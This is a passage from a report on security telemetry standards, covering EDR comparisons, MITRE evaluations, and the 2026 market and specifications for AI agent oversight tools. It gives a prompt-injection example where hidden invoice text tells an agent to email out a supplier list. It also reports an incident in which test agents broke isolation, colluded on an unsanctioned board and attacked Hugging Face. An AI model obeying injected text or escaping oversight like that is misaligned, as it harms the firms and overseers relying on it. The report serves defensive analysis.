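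The researchers used a language model, Claude Opus 4, to find the weaker signatures, and it made many mistakes. For Shellshock, it reported that the network monitor Zeek had recorded every sign of commands running on the server. Zeek monitors only network traffic, so it had recorded none. The researchers checked each report by hand, listed the errors and had the model rewrite the report until they found no more errors. This process removes false claims well, but a reviewer is less likely to notice a signature that the model never mentioned. The strong evidence came from the researchers' own reading of the logs and the attack code, so the 20% is more reliable than the 63%.

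The attacks were also easier to recognise than many real ones. They all ran on Linux, used ready-made code from the attack toolkit Metasploit and were not disguised. The containers had no ordinary users, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. In a busy company, the weak signatures would often match harmless activity.

### What EDR products record

A schema can't restore data that a product never recorded. The EDR Telemetry Project, run by volunteers, compares what EDR products record and publishes the results feature by feature. A product gets 1 point for each type of event it records fully and 0.5 for each it records partially, and the project multiplies these points by weights that are higher for important features. Suppose process creation has a weight of 1 and DNS queries 0.5. A product that records the first fully and the second partially would get 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25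 points.

These comparisons have found large differences between products. Uptycs, whose products build on the open-source sensor osquery, had the top Linux score, 15.60, in April 2025. The project published its first comparison for Macs in March 2026, and the winner, Phorion, reported in *#1 in the EDR Telemetry Project* that it had more than twice the points of its closest competitor. Both figures come from the winners' marketing pages, but they still suggest that products in the same category can give a customer very different amounts of data to export.

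A high score in the EDR Telemetry Project's table doesn't mean that a product is good at catching attackers. The project warns in its notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, that the table doesn't measure detection or prevention and leaves out add-on modules, which some vendors use to supply more records. Buyers often miss the warning. Magonia's *EDR Telemetry Project from Misleading to Actively Deceptive* collects forum posts in which people asked which EDR product to buy and got a link to the table with no explanation. The same critic accepts in *Why the EDR Telemetry Project Is Misleading* that the project's aim of getting vendors to disclose what they record, so that customers can write their own detection rules, is worthwhile.

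The table involves a small amount of normalisation, because volunteers decided that one vendor's event and another's both count as process creation even though the field names differ. A buyer can use the table to compare the products before choosing one, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to search both products' records.

### A shared test without a shared format

MITRE has tested EDR products since 2018 in its ATT&CK Evaluations, without requiring vendors to change their record formats. MITRE chooses a real group of attackers, copies its methods, and runs the same attack against each product. It then sorts each product's response to each step into one of several categories. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the categories used in 2022.

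| Category | What the product showed | If Word starts PowerShell |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | No record |
| Telemetry | The event happened | A record, but no alert |
| General | The event was malicious | An alert with no explanation |
| Tactic | Why the attacker did it | An alert saying the attacker wants to run code |
| Technique | How the attacker did it | An alert naming PowerShell, T1059.001 |

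MITRE's staff thus do by hand what a shared schema would let software do, though only for one or two simulated attacks a year. They publish the categories but not the underlying logs, so, as Shen and colleagues point out, the developer of a new product can't run it on the same data to see how it compares. MITRE also changed its categories and its way of counting between rounds, which makes it hard to compare a product's results over time.

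Even results for the same attack technique are less comparable between rounds than they look. In the 2020 round, every product that could have seen the technique "Archive Collected Data" did. Two years later, only one product in 30 did. This was because the attackers in the later round packed up stolen files in a different way, which ATT&CK gives the same number, and not because the products had become worse.

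Vendors don't apply ATT&CK technique numbers consistently either, according to Virkud, Inam and colleagues in *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*. The researchers compared 2,251 detection rules from Carbon Black, Splunk and Elastic and found 37 threats, such as particular malware or software flaws, covered by rules from at least two of the vendors. The vendors chose exactly the same techniques for one of these threats and had none in common for 19.

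Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two rules for the same malware may look for different behaviour. But in one case Splunk and Elastic had nearly identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled the activity as an attacker controlling the machine, while Splunk labelled it as data theft. An analyst could draw a different conclusion about the same event depending on which product the company had bought.

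### How vendors advertise unranked results

MITRE says that its evaluations "do not rank vendors", but Virkud and colleagues found 12 vendors that used the results in advertising. CrowdStrike claimed 100% detection in the 2020 round because it had detected something in each of the attack's 20 steps. MITRE had divided those steps into 174 smaller ones, and Shen and colleagues found that CrowdStrike missed 22 of these and raised no alarm for 88 of the 152 it detected.

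Viscusi's *SentinelOne Excels in 2024 MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the company's results as "100% detection accuracy". The 2024 round was the first in which MITRE recorded how many alerts each product produced. In CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors*, MITRE's William Booth said some products had higher false-positive rates than detection rates. A product that raises an alert for everything will detect every attack, so a claim of 100% means little unless the vendor also reports its false alarms. A Forrester analyst told SecurityWeek that a vendor making such a claim was probably showing only its favourable results, using unrealistic settings, or treating the exercise as a contest.

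SE Labs (2024), a commercial lab, tested five EDR products and gave them detection scores ranging from 59% to 100%. All five detected some part of every targeted attack, so even the product that scored 59% could truthfully have advertised that it had detected 100% of the attacks.

Several large vendors then left MITRE's test. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would skip that year's round, saying it wanted to concentrate on its own security programme and products (Selvaraj, 2025). SentinelOne (2025) and Palo Alto Networks (2025) followed in September and gave similar reasons. Palo Alto Networks also used its announcement to advertise its "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two rounds. Techzine reports that the number of participants fell from 30 in 2022 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025.

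Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, told Infosecurity Magazine that the test took vendors a lot of time and that MITRE might have made it too hard that year. MITRE had also stopped holding the annual forum where vendors helped set the test's goals. Others blamed the marketing. The magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) quotes an engineering director at CrowdStrike who called the evaluations "vendor theater". CrowdStrike took part that year and competes with all three companies that left.

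Lack of time can't fully explain the withdrawals from MITRE's test. By September 2026 Palo Alto Networks had joined PIVOT, a six-month test by SE Labs, along with Broadcom, CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Sophos. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that PIVOT will follow whole attacks and publish its results in January 2027, after analysts from Gartner and Forrester have examined the evidence. Palo Alto Networks may have had more engineers available by then, or it may have preferred a different test. Vendors could leave MITRE's test and still keep the ATT&CK labels in their products, so they gave up nothing their customers relied on, though buyers lost one way to compare products.

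### Conformance tests for logins

The US government's lab and the Liberty Alliance published lists of the SAML products that had passed their tests. The lists are good evidence that compatible products existed. But a vendor that failed could fix its software and try again, and the lists don't show how often that happened, so they are poor evidence of how difficult compatibility was to achieve.

The OpenID Foundation has certified OpenID Connect products since 2015. A developer runs the foundation's test software and publishes the results, which costs much less than sending a product to a government lab. The tests for relying parties require the product to reject bad logins, such as those with an ID token that has an invalid signature or was meant for another service.

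OpenID Connect software has needed such tests as much as SAML software did. In 2017 Christian Mainka and colleagues tested the software libraries that the OpenID Foundation listed for developers and found that 75% were vulnerable to at least one simple attack that works when the software omits a single check. The specification already required such checks, but ordinary users never send forged tokens, so a developer could omit a check without anybody noticing.

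### What buyers say and what they choose

The best-known figure on demand for open security standards comes from *Technology Perspectives from Cybersecurity Professionals* (Oltsik, 2022), for which the research firm Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG) surveyed 280 members of the Information Systems Security Association (ISSA), a professional body. In the survey, 77% wanted vendors to support more open standards, including 41% who strongly agreed, and 83% thought future products would work together only if the industry established standards.

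The same people gave openness a low priority when they described how their organisations buy. They could choose up to three considerations from a list of eleven.

| Consideration | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Cost | 46% |
| Integration with other products | 37% |
| Ease of use | 32% |
| High ratings from analysts or testing organisations | 30% |
| Ability to customise | 27% |
| Vendor's reputation | 18% |
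| Openness, such as support for open standards | 16% |

The two answers are consistent. Respondents could agree that vendors should support open standards without giving anything up, but to choose openness as a top consideration they had to leave out something else. The first question was also about their personal opinion, and the second was about their organisation. Of the respondents, 39% managed nobody, and an analyst may badly want a common schema but have no say in what the company buys.

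Buyers cared much more about integration than about openness, and a single vendor can sell integration without an open standard. When Oltsik asked what a security "platform" should be, 67% described an open suite of products from several vendors. But 38% said their organisations tended to buy integrated platforms, compared with 24% that tended to buy the best individual products. In addition, 21% were already reducing their number of vendors, and 25% were considering it.

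Organisations were more likely to work around the problem at their own expense than to press vendors to fix it. To make their products work together, 46% had used a SIEM to combine the data, while 21% had encouraged vendors to cooperate and 19% had looked into open standards. Oltsik thought that vendors gave most standards "little more than lip service" and would change quickly if large customers insisted. The US government's experience with SAML supports this view, but the survey didn't test it.

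These answers are self-reported, and the survey didn't examine contracts or ask how much more a buyer would pay for a product with open records. Its respondents were mostly North American and all belonged to a professional association, so they probably knew more about standards than the average buyer. Enterprise Strategy Group's *ESG/ISSA Cybersecurity Process and Technology Survey* (2022) dates the fieldwork to the last twelve days of December 2021, eight months before OCSF's launch. Buyers who can now ask for a schema by name may give openness higher priority.

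Buyers may be easier to reach through industry analysts and testing organisations. Nearly twice as many respondents chose high ratings as chose openness. If PIVOT or Gartner's Magic Quadrant scored products on the records they export, some buyers who never ask about standards would still favour products that follow them.

### Comparable records can still be incomplete

Suppose two companies convert their web logs to OCSF, and the same attacker breaks into each with a POST request. One detection rule will run on both sets of records, so the companies don't have to write it twice. But if neither set includes the body of the request, a rule that looks for malicious commands in the body will miss both break-ins. Both sets could still pass a conformance test that only checks whether the required fields are present and correctly named.

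A specification for security records therefore has to settle which facts a product must record as well as what to call them, and the names are easier to agree on. Requiring the body of every POST request would have exposed more of the attacks in the experiment, but it would also have put customers' passwords and messages in companies' logs. A schema's maintainers could require something less intrusive, such as the body's length or a short extract when it contains commands. Holeman and colleagues published their framework and data, so anyone can add such a field, rerun the 50 attacks and count how many more entries become visible.

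## The market for AI agent oversight tools in 2026, and who can impose a standard on it

In late 2026 a company could choose from about a hundred agent oversight tools, which differed in how they recorded and controlled what agents did. Larger security companies were buying the toolmakers, and analysts hadn't settled on a name for the products. The US standards agency NIST wants common standards for agents but can't require them. AI developers and cloud firms have more power to impose standards because they decide which records of an agent's work exist, but so far each has its own interfaces.

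### What the tools do

Suppose Maria's engineering firm gives her an AI agent that reads suppliers' invoices in her mailbox and enters them in the accounting system. An attacker sends an invoice with an instruction, in white text on a white background, to e-mail the firm's supplier list to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, works if the model follows the hidden instruction. Five kinds of tool could help.

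- A prompt filter checks the text that goes into and out of the model, and it might recognise the hidden instruction and block it.
- An access gateway controls which other software the agent can use. Many agents reach other software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, and a gateway could let Maria's agent read mail but not send it.
- A runtime monitor watches the agent as it works and can stop it. Some also confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off environment, from which it can't contact an unapproved address.
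- An identity tool gives the agent its own account, so that an administrator can cancel the agent's access without locking Maria out.
- An audit tool records each step. Agentmetry, for example, links its records in a chain, according to Agent Security Index's *Agentmetry*, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the links after it.

The firm would probably need more than one of these. If the agent's job includes answering suppliers, the gateway has to let it send mail, so the firm depends on the filter or the monitor to catch the theft.

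Many products do several of these jobs. In June, AMTSO (2026), an association that writes guidelines for testing security products, published a draft on how to test agentic security products. The draft defines these products to include gateways, controls inside the agent, browser and endpoint components, operating-system controls, cloud services and features of an agent platform. A tester would have to compare a browser extension with a feature of a cloud service, which is harder than comparing two EDR sensors.

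### Counting the tools

Agent Security Index, a website that lists these products, had 102 tools in six groups on 20 November 2026. It counted 42 as open source and 28 as acquired or owned by a parent company. Its *State of AI Agent Security Tools, October 2026* (2026) gives a more detailed breakdown of the 83 tools the site listed on 24 October.

| Group | Tools, 20 November | Tools, 24 October | Open source, wholly or partly (October) | With an acquisition record (October) |
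|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filters | 17 | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| MCP gateways and scanners | 17 | 14 | 11 | 1 |
| Runtime monitors | 23 | 12 | 1 | 2 |
| Identity | 16 | 15 | 2 | 4 |
| Audit and observability | 13 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Simulated attacks | 16 | 14 | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 102 | 83 | 37 | 23 |

The number of runtime monitors listed on the site nearly doubled in four weeks, but the market didn't grow that fast. The site was still adding products that already existed. For example, it listed NVIDIA's OpenShell on 22 October, more than three weeks after NVIDIA announced its general release.

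The total of 102 also overstates the number of working oversight tools. The 16 tools in the last group attack agents before deployment to find weaknesses, so they don't oversee agents at work. The remaining 86 include LLM Guard, which its developers no longer maintain, and Vigil, whose code last changed in January 2024. The site checks each listing against the vendor's own pages or another public source, but it hasn't tested any of the products.

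The November count of 42 open-source tools appears to include tools that also have a paid version, as 16 of the 37 counted in October did. Open-source code isn't the same as an open specification, because one company can still decide the format of the records in the next release. The 28 tools labeled "acquired or parent-owned" seem to include agentgateway, which a foundation hosts and nobody bought. But the site doesn't apply that label to products that Cisco and CrowdStrike sell under their own names, so the count understates how much of the market belongs to established companies.

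A second directory, Yuntona, lists 147 tools. It covers generative AI security in general as well as agent security, and it accepts products that are nearly operational. But it leaves out tools that add little to those already listed, which should lower its count. One curator runs it and used AI to help map the tools to known risks. Both directories support a rough figure of a hundred or more products, though neither is a complete count.

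### Separate connections and separate rules

The number of connections that products need is better evidence of how fragmented the market is than the number of products, because a hundred products could share one format. CrowdStrike's Falcon Guardian has separate hooks for five coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenCode and Cursor), according to Agent Security Index's *Agent runtime security & posture*. A hook is a point at which the agent's software lets another program see an action or stop it. If all 23 runtime monitors supported these five agents in the same way, their makers would maintain 115 connections, compared with 28 if they all used one common interface. The real number is below 115, because some of the products watch networks or cloud services instead.

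Products also differ in the language customers use to write rules. OpenShell reads its policies from YAML text files. According to Agent Security Index's *17 MCP gateways and scanners*, agentgateway filters requests with expressions in another language, CEL. On 28 October Cisco released a third language, Project Quarry, for finding attacks that take several steps. Some of this variety is reasonable, since restricting an agent and searching its records are different jobs. But a customer who replaces OpenShell with a rival product will probably have to rewrite its policies, just as an EDR customer who switches products has to rewrite detection rules.

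Customers also can't easily compare prices before they buy. Of the 62 tools that weren't purely open source in October, 38 had no public price that the index could find.

### Established vendors buy the makers

The security foundation OWASP (2026) lists five of its former sponsors that larger companies have acquired. *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026) reports more deals for companies that manage agents' identities. Some of the acquired products already no longer exist separately.

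| Product or company | Buyer | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Check Point | Renamed Check Point AI Guardrails |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Renamed F5 AI Guardrails |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | Part of SentinelOne's Singularity platform |
| Astrix | Cisco | No new standalone licences |
| LLM Guard | Palo Alto Networks, with its maker Protect AI | Archived in July 2026 |

The index's October report has 23 acquisition records, 14 with a first date in 2026 and 9 with one in 2025. Two of them cover the same purchase, of Protect AI. Half of the audit tools had an acquisition record. These tools produce an agent's records, so their new owners will have considerable influence over what those records look like. Some of the buyers are not security vendors. Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, completed its purchase of Arize Phoenix on 1 October, and Harvey,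 which makes AI tools for lawyers, announced in September that it was buying Guardrails AI.

These acquisitions could help or hurt a common format. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all backed OCSF at its launch, so they have engineers who know the format and could apply it to the products they bought. But a company that sells the filter, the gateway and the monitor together can connect them in any format, as EDR vendors did with their sensors and consoles. Unless customers ask for OCSF, the company has no reason to use it for records that leave the suite.

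New companies are still raising money. HiddenLayer announced a $100 million funding round and Lasso Security a $30 million round on the same day in September. In Zorz's interview, Jonathan Care of the analyst firm KuppingerCole predicted that gateways and the AI developers' own safeguards will absorb products that only detect prompt injection. He expects the surviving category to consist of products that decide, while an agent is working, what it may do and on whose behalf. Care helped define the market for fraud software at Gartner, and he thinks it developed the same way, from separate detectors to systems that made decisions during a payment. If he is right, a specification that covers only prompt filters could lose most of its users within a few years.

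### Four names from one analyst firm

Gartner, which coined the term "guardian agents," predicted that they would capture 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030 (Gartner, 2025). It published its first Market Guide for them on 25 February 2026. According to the guide, as quoted by The Hacker News (2026), guardian agents "supervise AI agents, helping ensure agent actions align with goals and boundaries." A vendor can meet this definition with any record format or none. A Market Guide doesn't rank vendors, so they have less to compete for than in a Magic Quadrant.

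Gartner then used other names. In September it placed start-ups on a chart for "AI application security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Akto named pioneer in Gartner's AI security quadrant*). In October it published a report on innovations in "agentic AI security" (Lagonsin, 2026, *Airrived named Gartner cool vendor in agentic AI security*). The first name with a Magic Quadrant was "AI agent management platforms". *Microsoft named a Leader in the 2026 Gartner® Magic Quadrant™* (Abdo and Smith, 2026) announced on 3 November that Microsoft's Agent 365 was among the leaders. These labels overlap but differ in meaning, because a product that manages agents may do much more than supervise them, and one that protects AI applications may have nothing to do with agents.

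Vendors have their own terms for these tools. CrowdStrike sells Falcon Guardian as "AI detection and response", which follows the pattern of EDR and XDR, and Noma Security uses the short form "AI-DR". OWASP's *AI Security Solutions Landscape for Agentic AI Q2 2026* (2026) sorts products by the stage of development at which a company uses them, which avoids the need for a category name.

The category doesn't have a settled name yet. The theory of timing suggests that a specification has its best chance soon after a name catches on, so it may be too early to write one. But vendors are already shipping hooks, policy files and log formats. The name "AI agent management platforms" may have an advantage because it already has a Magic Quadrant. If that name catches on, the category will suit companies such as Microsoft, which supply both agents and tools for managing them, and small makers of monitors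 may have trouble getting into the Magic Quadrant.

### The Hugging Face break-in and NVIDIA's platform

Companies began to worry about controlling agents before many of them used any. In a Gartner poll of 147 technology executives in May 2025, 28% had deployed at least a few agents. By April 2026, only 13% of organisations thought they had the right governance for agents, according to Gartner (2026). Gartner estimated that guardian agents received less than 1% of businesses' budgets for agentic AI and forecast that this share would reach 5 to 7% by 2028, according to IT Brew's *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market* (2026). Gartner also sells advice on which of these products to buy, so it benefits when customers take the category seriously.

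An incident in July 2026 made the danger much easier to explain to a board of directors. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, described the incident in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have wanted to learn how OpenAI would score them.

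NVIDIA launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September and said it built the platform because of recent breakouts from evaluation environments (NVIDIA, 2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia launches safety platform to stop AI agents going rogue* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that the platform could have prevented the Hugging Face hack. The claim is plausible but hard to check. A sandbox that refuses every unapproved connection would have blocked the attack if OpenAI had configured it correctly, but OpenAI had already meant to isolate its agents.

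The platform has two parts. OpenShell, which is open source, runs each agent in a sandbox. A supervisor program checks the agent's outgoing requests against a policy, and the operating system's kernel enforces limits on files and processes. The second part, Sentry, is optional and runs on BlueField-4, a separate NVIDIA processor that handles network traffic. In NVIDIA's largest systems, Sentry sits on the only path between the agent and the model. An agent that takes over the computer it runs on could switch off a monitor there, but would still have to get past Sentry to reach the model. NVIDIA says Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds.

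Mascellino (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* that more than 100 organisations are working with the platform, including Anthropic, Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. "Working with" can mean anything from a finished product to a few meetings. Noma has connected its runtime product to OpenShell, and Salesforce lets people use Slack to approve an agent's requests for more permissions.

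NVIDIA's approach resembles what ArcSight did with its log format. NVIDIA gives away the part that other companies have to connect to and sells the hardware, and it gains if customers feel safe enough to run more agents. Anyone can copy OpenShell's code, and NVIDIA says it also runs on Arm and Intel processors, so customers aren't tied to NVIDIA for OpenShell, but they do need NVIDIA's chip to run Sentry.

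NVIDIA also decides what OpenShell records. On 3 November a new release began writing its audit logs only in version 1.8.0 of OCSF, an open specification, and any tool that read older versions of the schema had to change. Adopting a recent version was good for the specification, but one company made the decision, and users of the new release had to accept it.

### What is binding and what is voluntary

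Five groups could push vendors towards a common format, but none of them currently requires one.

| Group | What exists | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | Guidelines, research and a concept paper on agents' identity | No |
| European Union | A duty to keep logs for high-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 |
| ISO and the European standards bodies | Standards for AI logging and management | No, but following some of them can help prove compliance with EU law |
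| Large buyers | Trials and discussions with vendors | Only if they put a format in their contracts |
| AI developers and cloud firms | Hooks, programming interfaces and logs | In practice, for anyone who needs the data |

### NIST's initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned that without reliable agents that work together, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". The agency planned to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity.

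NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says its standards work is meant to produce "voluntary guidelines". NIST began with two requests for comment. One, on the security of agents, closed on 9 March, and the other, on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorization, closed on 2 April. NIST then planned listening sessions about what was holding back the use of AI in particular industries.

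The concept paper covers the part of the problem with the best existing standards. If an agent books a flight for Maria, the travel service has to establish which agent it is, who sent it and what it may spend. OAuth and OpenID Connect already handle similar checks for people and apps. Akto, which sells agent security, reads the paper as a plan to extend existing enterprise identity standards to agents rather than invent a separate framework. That would leave vendors with less to build and argue about. Identity tools also serve two organisations at once, the condition that helped SAML most.

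NIST's record suggests that a guideline needs a purchasing rule behind it to be adopted. Scanner vendors added SCAP support to win government sales. NIST's plans for standards around CEE had no such rule and came to nothing. Its announcement of the agent initiative doesn't include one either. Another part of the government, such as the budget office or the GSA, would have to issue it.

### The EU's logging duties

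The EU's AI Act contains the strongest legal requirement for records of what an AI system does. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Companies that supply or use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These duties don't yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, was published in the EU's Official Journal nine days earlier (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems that are high-risk because of what they are used for, such as hiring or credit scoring, now have until December 2027, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The Slovenian regulator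 AKOS notes that the amended law still regulates AI according to risk.

Even then, these duties won't apply to many agents. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk, but Maria's invoice agent probably isn't. The law also doesn't prescribe an event schema. Article 12 lists specific facts that a log must contain, such as when each use began and ended, only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two vendors of hiring agents could therefore both comply while keeping logs in incompatible formats.

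Technical standards could fill this gap. ISO and the IEC, two international standards bodies, began drafting a standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which their European counterparts planned to adopt. European standards of this kind are voluntary, but if the Commission accepts one and publishes a reference to it, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. Most companies would rather follow such a standard than persuade a regulator that their own method is as good. The better-known ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI, and a company can be certified to it without adopting a common log format.

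The delay shows that a legal deadline depends on standards being ready in time. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses were concerned about the August 2026 date because there were too few standards and technical guidelines. The GSA could demand SAML because it already existed, but the EU set its date before the standards were ready and then had to move it. Vendors now have until December 2027 to settle on their own formats, and the finished standards may have to accommodate them.

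### What large buyers have asked for

Large buyers are showing interest but not demanding a format. *NVIDIA unveils security architecture that can stop AI agents crossing set boundaries* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the Spanish banks BBVA and Santander are exploring NVIDIA's design as a framework for agent safety. The information comes from NVIDIA's announcement, and exploring the design does not commit the banks to using it. Banks have good reason to care about records because they have to explain their decisions to regulators and will probably use agents from several suppliers. If a few of them wrote the same export format into their contracts, they could do for agents what the US government did for SAML. These contracts would be most useful if the banks signed them before writing hundreds of policies for one vendor's product.

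### Companies that decide which records exist

An oversight tool can record some of what an agent does without the developer's help. If a coding agent deletes a folder on a laptop, an EDR sensor can record which program deleted it and when. But it's hard to tell from that record whether the user asked for the deletion, the agent misunderstood the request, or the agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page. To find out, an investigator needs the user's request, the text the agent read and the action it chose. Only the agent's own software reliably has all three, and the developer decides whether a hook passes them to the oversight tool.

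This gives AI developers much the same position as Microsoft has on Windows. CrowdStrike can put its own sensor on a laptop, but it depends on Anthropic, OpenAI and others to see what their coding agents are doing. A developer can break every tool that relies on a hook by changing it, and any fact it leaves out of its records is unavailable to those tools.

The customer depends even more on the supplier when an agent runs in the supplier's cloud, because the customer may have no computer on which to install a sensor. Deckard, an open-source scanner, finds such agents by querying the platforms that host them, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. CrowdStrike's support for agents on Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore had not yet reached beta testing in November. The EU's logging duty doesn't solve this problem, since a customer has to keep only the logs it controls.

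The cloud firms also compete with the companies that need their data, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google each sell their own prompt filters. AgilePoint, a software vendor that promotes independent governance tools, repeats a Gartner finding that none of the three offers a complete guardian agent product. A customer with agents on several clouds would therefore still need another product, which would have to read each cloud's records.

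AI developers have some reason to cooperate. No single company dominates coding agents as Microsoft dominates desktop computers, and the theory suggests that rivals of similar size agree on compatibility more easily. A bank may also refuse to use an agent that it can't monitor, so good records help a developer sell its agents. As with log formats, developers should be more willing to share records with oversight tools than to let customers move their policies and agents' stored work to a competitor. They would therefore resist a common record format less than a common format for controls.

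## Open specifications for recording and checking what AI agents do

AI developers decide which facts about an agent's work reach other companies' products, but they can share a format for those facts. By late 2026 several groups had published event schemas with fields for AI agents, and another specification, TRACE, described signed evidence of an agent's run. The schemas are mostly consistent in how they record models and tools, and are weakest at recording human approval.

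### One deletion and four possible mistakes

Suppose Peter Berg, a customer of Maria's engineering firm, asks the firm to erase his data. The firm has two customers of that name, C-1042 and C-1077, and the request came from C-1042. At 9:00 Maria tells an agent to delete his record. The firm's policy requires a manager to approve deletions, so the agent's software shows Tom, her manager, the question "Delete Peter Berg's record?" He clicks yes at 9:05. A minute later the agent deletes the record for C-1077, the wrong customer.

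| What may have gone wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Maria gave the wrong customer number | Her request |
| The agent chose the wrong Peter Berg | The tool's arguments and the agent's stated reason |
| Tom didn't know which customer he was approving | The approval, including what his screen showed |
| The policy let the software leave out the number | The version of the policy that applied |

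To tell these apart, an investigator needs to know which agent acted, for whom, which tool it used and what arguments (inputs) it gave the tool. The investigator also needs the approval, the policy and the agent's stated reason.

### How the agent reaches the customer database

Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 so that developers could connect a tool to many AI applications without writing a new connection for each. A program that offers tools is an MCP server. The agent's software asks the server which tools it has, and the server answers with their names, descriptions and expected inputs. When the model chooses a tool, the agent's software sends a request like this:

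```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 9,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_customer",
    "arguments": {"customer_id": "C-1077"}
  }
}
```

Every MCP product writes the tool's name and arguments in the same fields of a request, so any vendor's gateway can read them. But MCP doesn't require anyone to keep the request, and the request doesn't contain Maria's instruction or Tom's approval. An agent can also act without MCP, for example when a coding agent runs a command directly on a laptop.

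OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all announced support for MCP within about seven months. This fits the pattern from identity federation, because the agent and the tool often come from different companies and the call fails if they don't share a format. In December 2025 Anthropic gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body under the Linux Foundation that it started with OpenAI and Block. MCP thus moved from one vendor to a neutral body after competitors had adopted it, a step ArcSight never took with its log format.

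For connections over the web, MCP uses OAuth to control access. Maria logs in, and the agent's software gets a token that lets it use the customer database. With an ordinary token, the database may record the deletion as if Maria had done it herself. An OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2020 solves this by letting a token name both of them:

```
{
  "sub": "maria@firm.example",
  "act": {"sub": "records-agent"},
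  "aud": "https://customers.firm.example",
  "scope": "customers.delete",
  "exp": 1796461800
}
```

Here "sub" is the person and "act" is the agent acting for her. MCP has optional extensions of its own for two other situations. One lets a company's identity provider decide which MCP servers employees' agents may use. The other gives a token to an agent that works without a user, such as one that cleans up the database every night, so there is no person to list in the token.

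The token also permits more than Tom approved. He agreed to one deletion, but the token lets the agent delete any customer until 9:10. The database can check that the token is valid, but that check doesn't show whether Tom approved deleting C-1077.

### OpenTelemetry and the missing five minutes

OpenTelemetry, the project that took over Elastic's schema work in 2023, records software activity as spans. A span has a start, an end and a link to the operation that caused it. Maria's request might produce these three:

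| Time | Span | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00:00 to 9:06:02 | invoke_agent | The agent worked on Maria's request |
| 9:00:01 to 9:00:04 | chat | The model chose the delete tool |
| 9:06:00 to 9:06:01 | execute_tool | The tool deleted the record |

The trace shows a gap of almost six minutes but not that the software was waiting for Tom. An engineer investigating a slow agent would notice the delay but wouldn't learn that a person had made a decision during it.

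OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists what a product should record when somebody invokes an agent. Only the operation and the model's provider are always required. The agent's name and ID are required when available. The list has no field for an approval, a policy or the person the agent acts for.

The chat history, which includes tool calls and their arguments, is opt-in because it may contain personal data. A product can therefore follow the conventions without recording which customer the agent deleted. If the firm switches the history on, its logs may still hold Peter Berg's details after the agent deletes them from the database. The firm could avoid this by recording only the customer number.

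OpenTelemetry's working group on generative AI started in April 2024 (Greptime, 2026). Its work has since moved from OpenTelemetry's main set of conventions to a separate repository, which was created on 5 May 2026 and had 123 open issues 17 days later (OpenTelemetry, 2026). *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June and reports that on 21 August the repository was still labelled "Development" and had no official release. That was at least 843 days after the group started, longer than the average IETF standard took in Simcoe's study. Unlike the team behind CEE, however, this group published early drafts that developers could use.

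Business Tech Navigator nevertheless reported that the group had released a stable specification. A buyer who believed this might put field names in a contract even though the project could still change them. The project has already changed some names, for example replacing "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name" in version 1.37. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* says that existing software should keep sending the old names unless the user chooses the new ones. Two products can therefore follow these instructions and still record the same provider under different field names.

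Vendors are adopting the conventions anyway. TrueFoundry, where Wang's article appeared, documents the current names for its AI gateway and adds its own cost fields. Dynatrace's *Semantic Dictionary changelog version 1.321* (2025) shows that the company added many "gen_ai" fields in August 2025, including "gen_ai.guardrail.id" for a safety filter. OpenTelemetry's list for agents doesn't include that field, but a customer could easily mistake it for part of the common specification.

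The new repository also contains reference implementations and a table showing how well the Python ones comply. These could form the basis of a conformance test, which would help buyers more than a vendor's statement that it "supports OpenTelemetry".

### Two ways to write the deletion in OCSF

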